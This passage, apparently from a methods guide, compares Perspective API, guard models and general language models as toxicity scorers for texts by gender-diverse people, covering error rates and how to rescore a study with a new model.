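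As one measure against bias, OpenAI generated sentences from templates that were hateful when filled with the name of a demographic group and safe when filled with the name of an object, such as "black blanket". Adding 69,000 synthetic examples improved an earlier model's ability to detect hate. But these pairs contain no harmless sentences about a group, so they would not by themselves teach a model that "I am transgender" is harmless. Harmless sentences about groups were the core of Dixon and colleagues' remedy.

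**Guard models** are language models that developers have trained to recognise harmful content. Some take a written policy. ShieldGemma, for example, returns the probability that a text violates the policy in the prompt. Others use a fixed list of harms, which may have little to do with toxicity. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models and found that MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.60), while Llama Guard agreed much less with either of them (0.30 to 0.34). In one subset of texts, 69 per cent of Llama Guard's verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy. A researcher who counted every "unsafe" verdict as toxic would be measuring something quite different from toxicity.

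**General language models** give researchers the most freedom to define toxicity, but the choice of model can matter more than the definition. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks, about half of them harmful. The last column of the table applies the models' error rates to a hypothetical collection in which 2 per cent of texts are harmful.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Measured share if 2% are harmful |
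|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 25% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 19% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% | 85% |

The benchmarks include items designed to provoke false alarms, so the shares would be lower for ordinary posts. The models are also small, and the largest current models may do better. Still, none of the five would come close to the true 2 per cent without correction, and two with the same measured share miss very different amounts of harm. Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B flagged a harmless sentence in which someone comes out, while OLMo 2 did not flag an exclusionary statement with no slur. Hu found that dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than general models, though several missed more harm outside the areas their developers had designed them for.

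Writing a better definition into the prompt may not help much. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked four models to judge the same texts by separate criteria. One criterion concerned offensive wording and told the models to ignore mild, joking or quoted uses, but they often flagged such uses anyway. Another concerned the author's hostile intent. Of the news comments that met this criterion, GPT-5.2 caught 33 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 25 per cent.

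Zhang and colleagues derived their correct answers by applying rules to another language model's ratings. They checked only a sample of those ratings against human judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The pattern is still discouraging for research on gender-diverse people, because jokes and quoted abuse are two of the most likely sources of false positives in their tweets. A researcher can't assume that a model will ignore them just because the prompt includes that instruction.

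Language models may also have inherited some of Perspective's errors. Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, which would have removed harmless queer writing along with the abuse. A model trained on less of this writing may be worse at interpreting it.

The tests from 2025 and 2026 described earlier don't identify a best replacement for Perspective API on gender-diverse language. Chance and Chang found that neither guard models nor general models were consistently better on reclaimed slurs. No published test appears to compare any newer system's scores for texts by non-binary authors with its scores for texts by other authors.

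### Moving a study to a new scorer

If a study that began with Perspective switches to another model in January 2027, the safest course is to rescore the whole collection with one saved version of that model, including the texts that already have Perspective scores. If the old texts are gone, the two parts of the study are not comparable, and a conversion formula would need to be fitted separately for each gender group to avoid carrying over differences in error between groups.

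Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to keep a control set of texts and score it again whenever they add a model. Social scientists can do the same with a random sample from each pronoun group. If they have people label that sample once, they can reuse the labels to measure every later scorer's errors and correct its estimates, for as long as they keep the texts. A paper should report the model version, the date of scoring, the threshold and the full prompt if there was one. With Perspective, only the date of scoring could identify the version, and many published scores don't include it.
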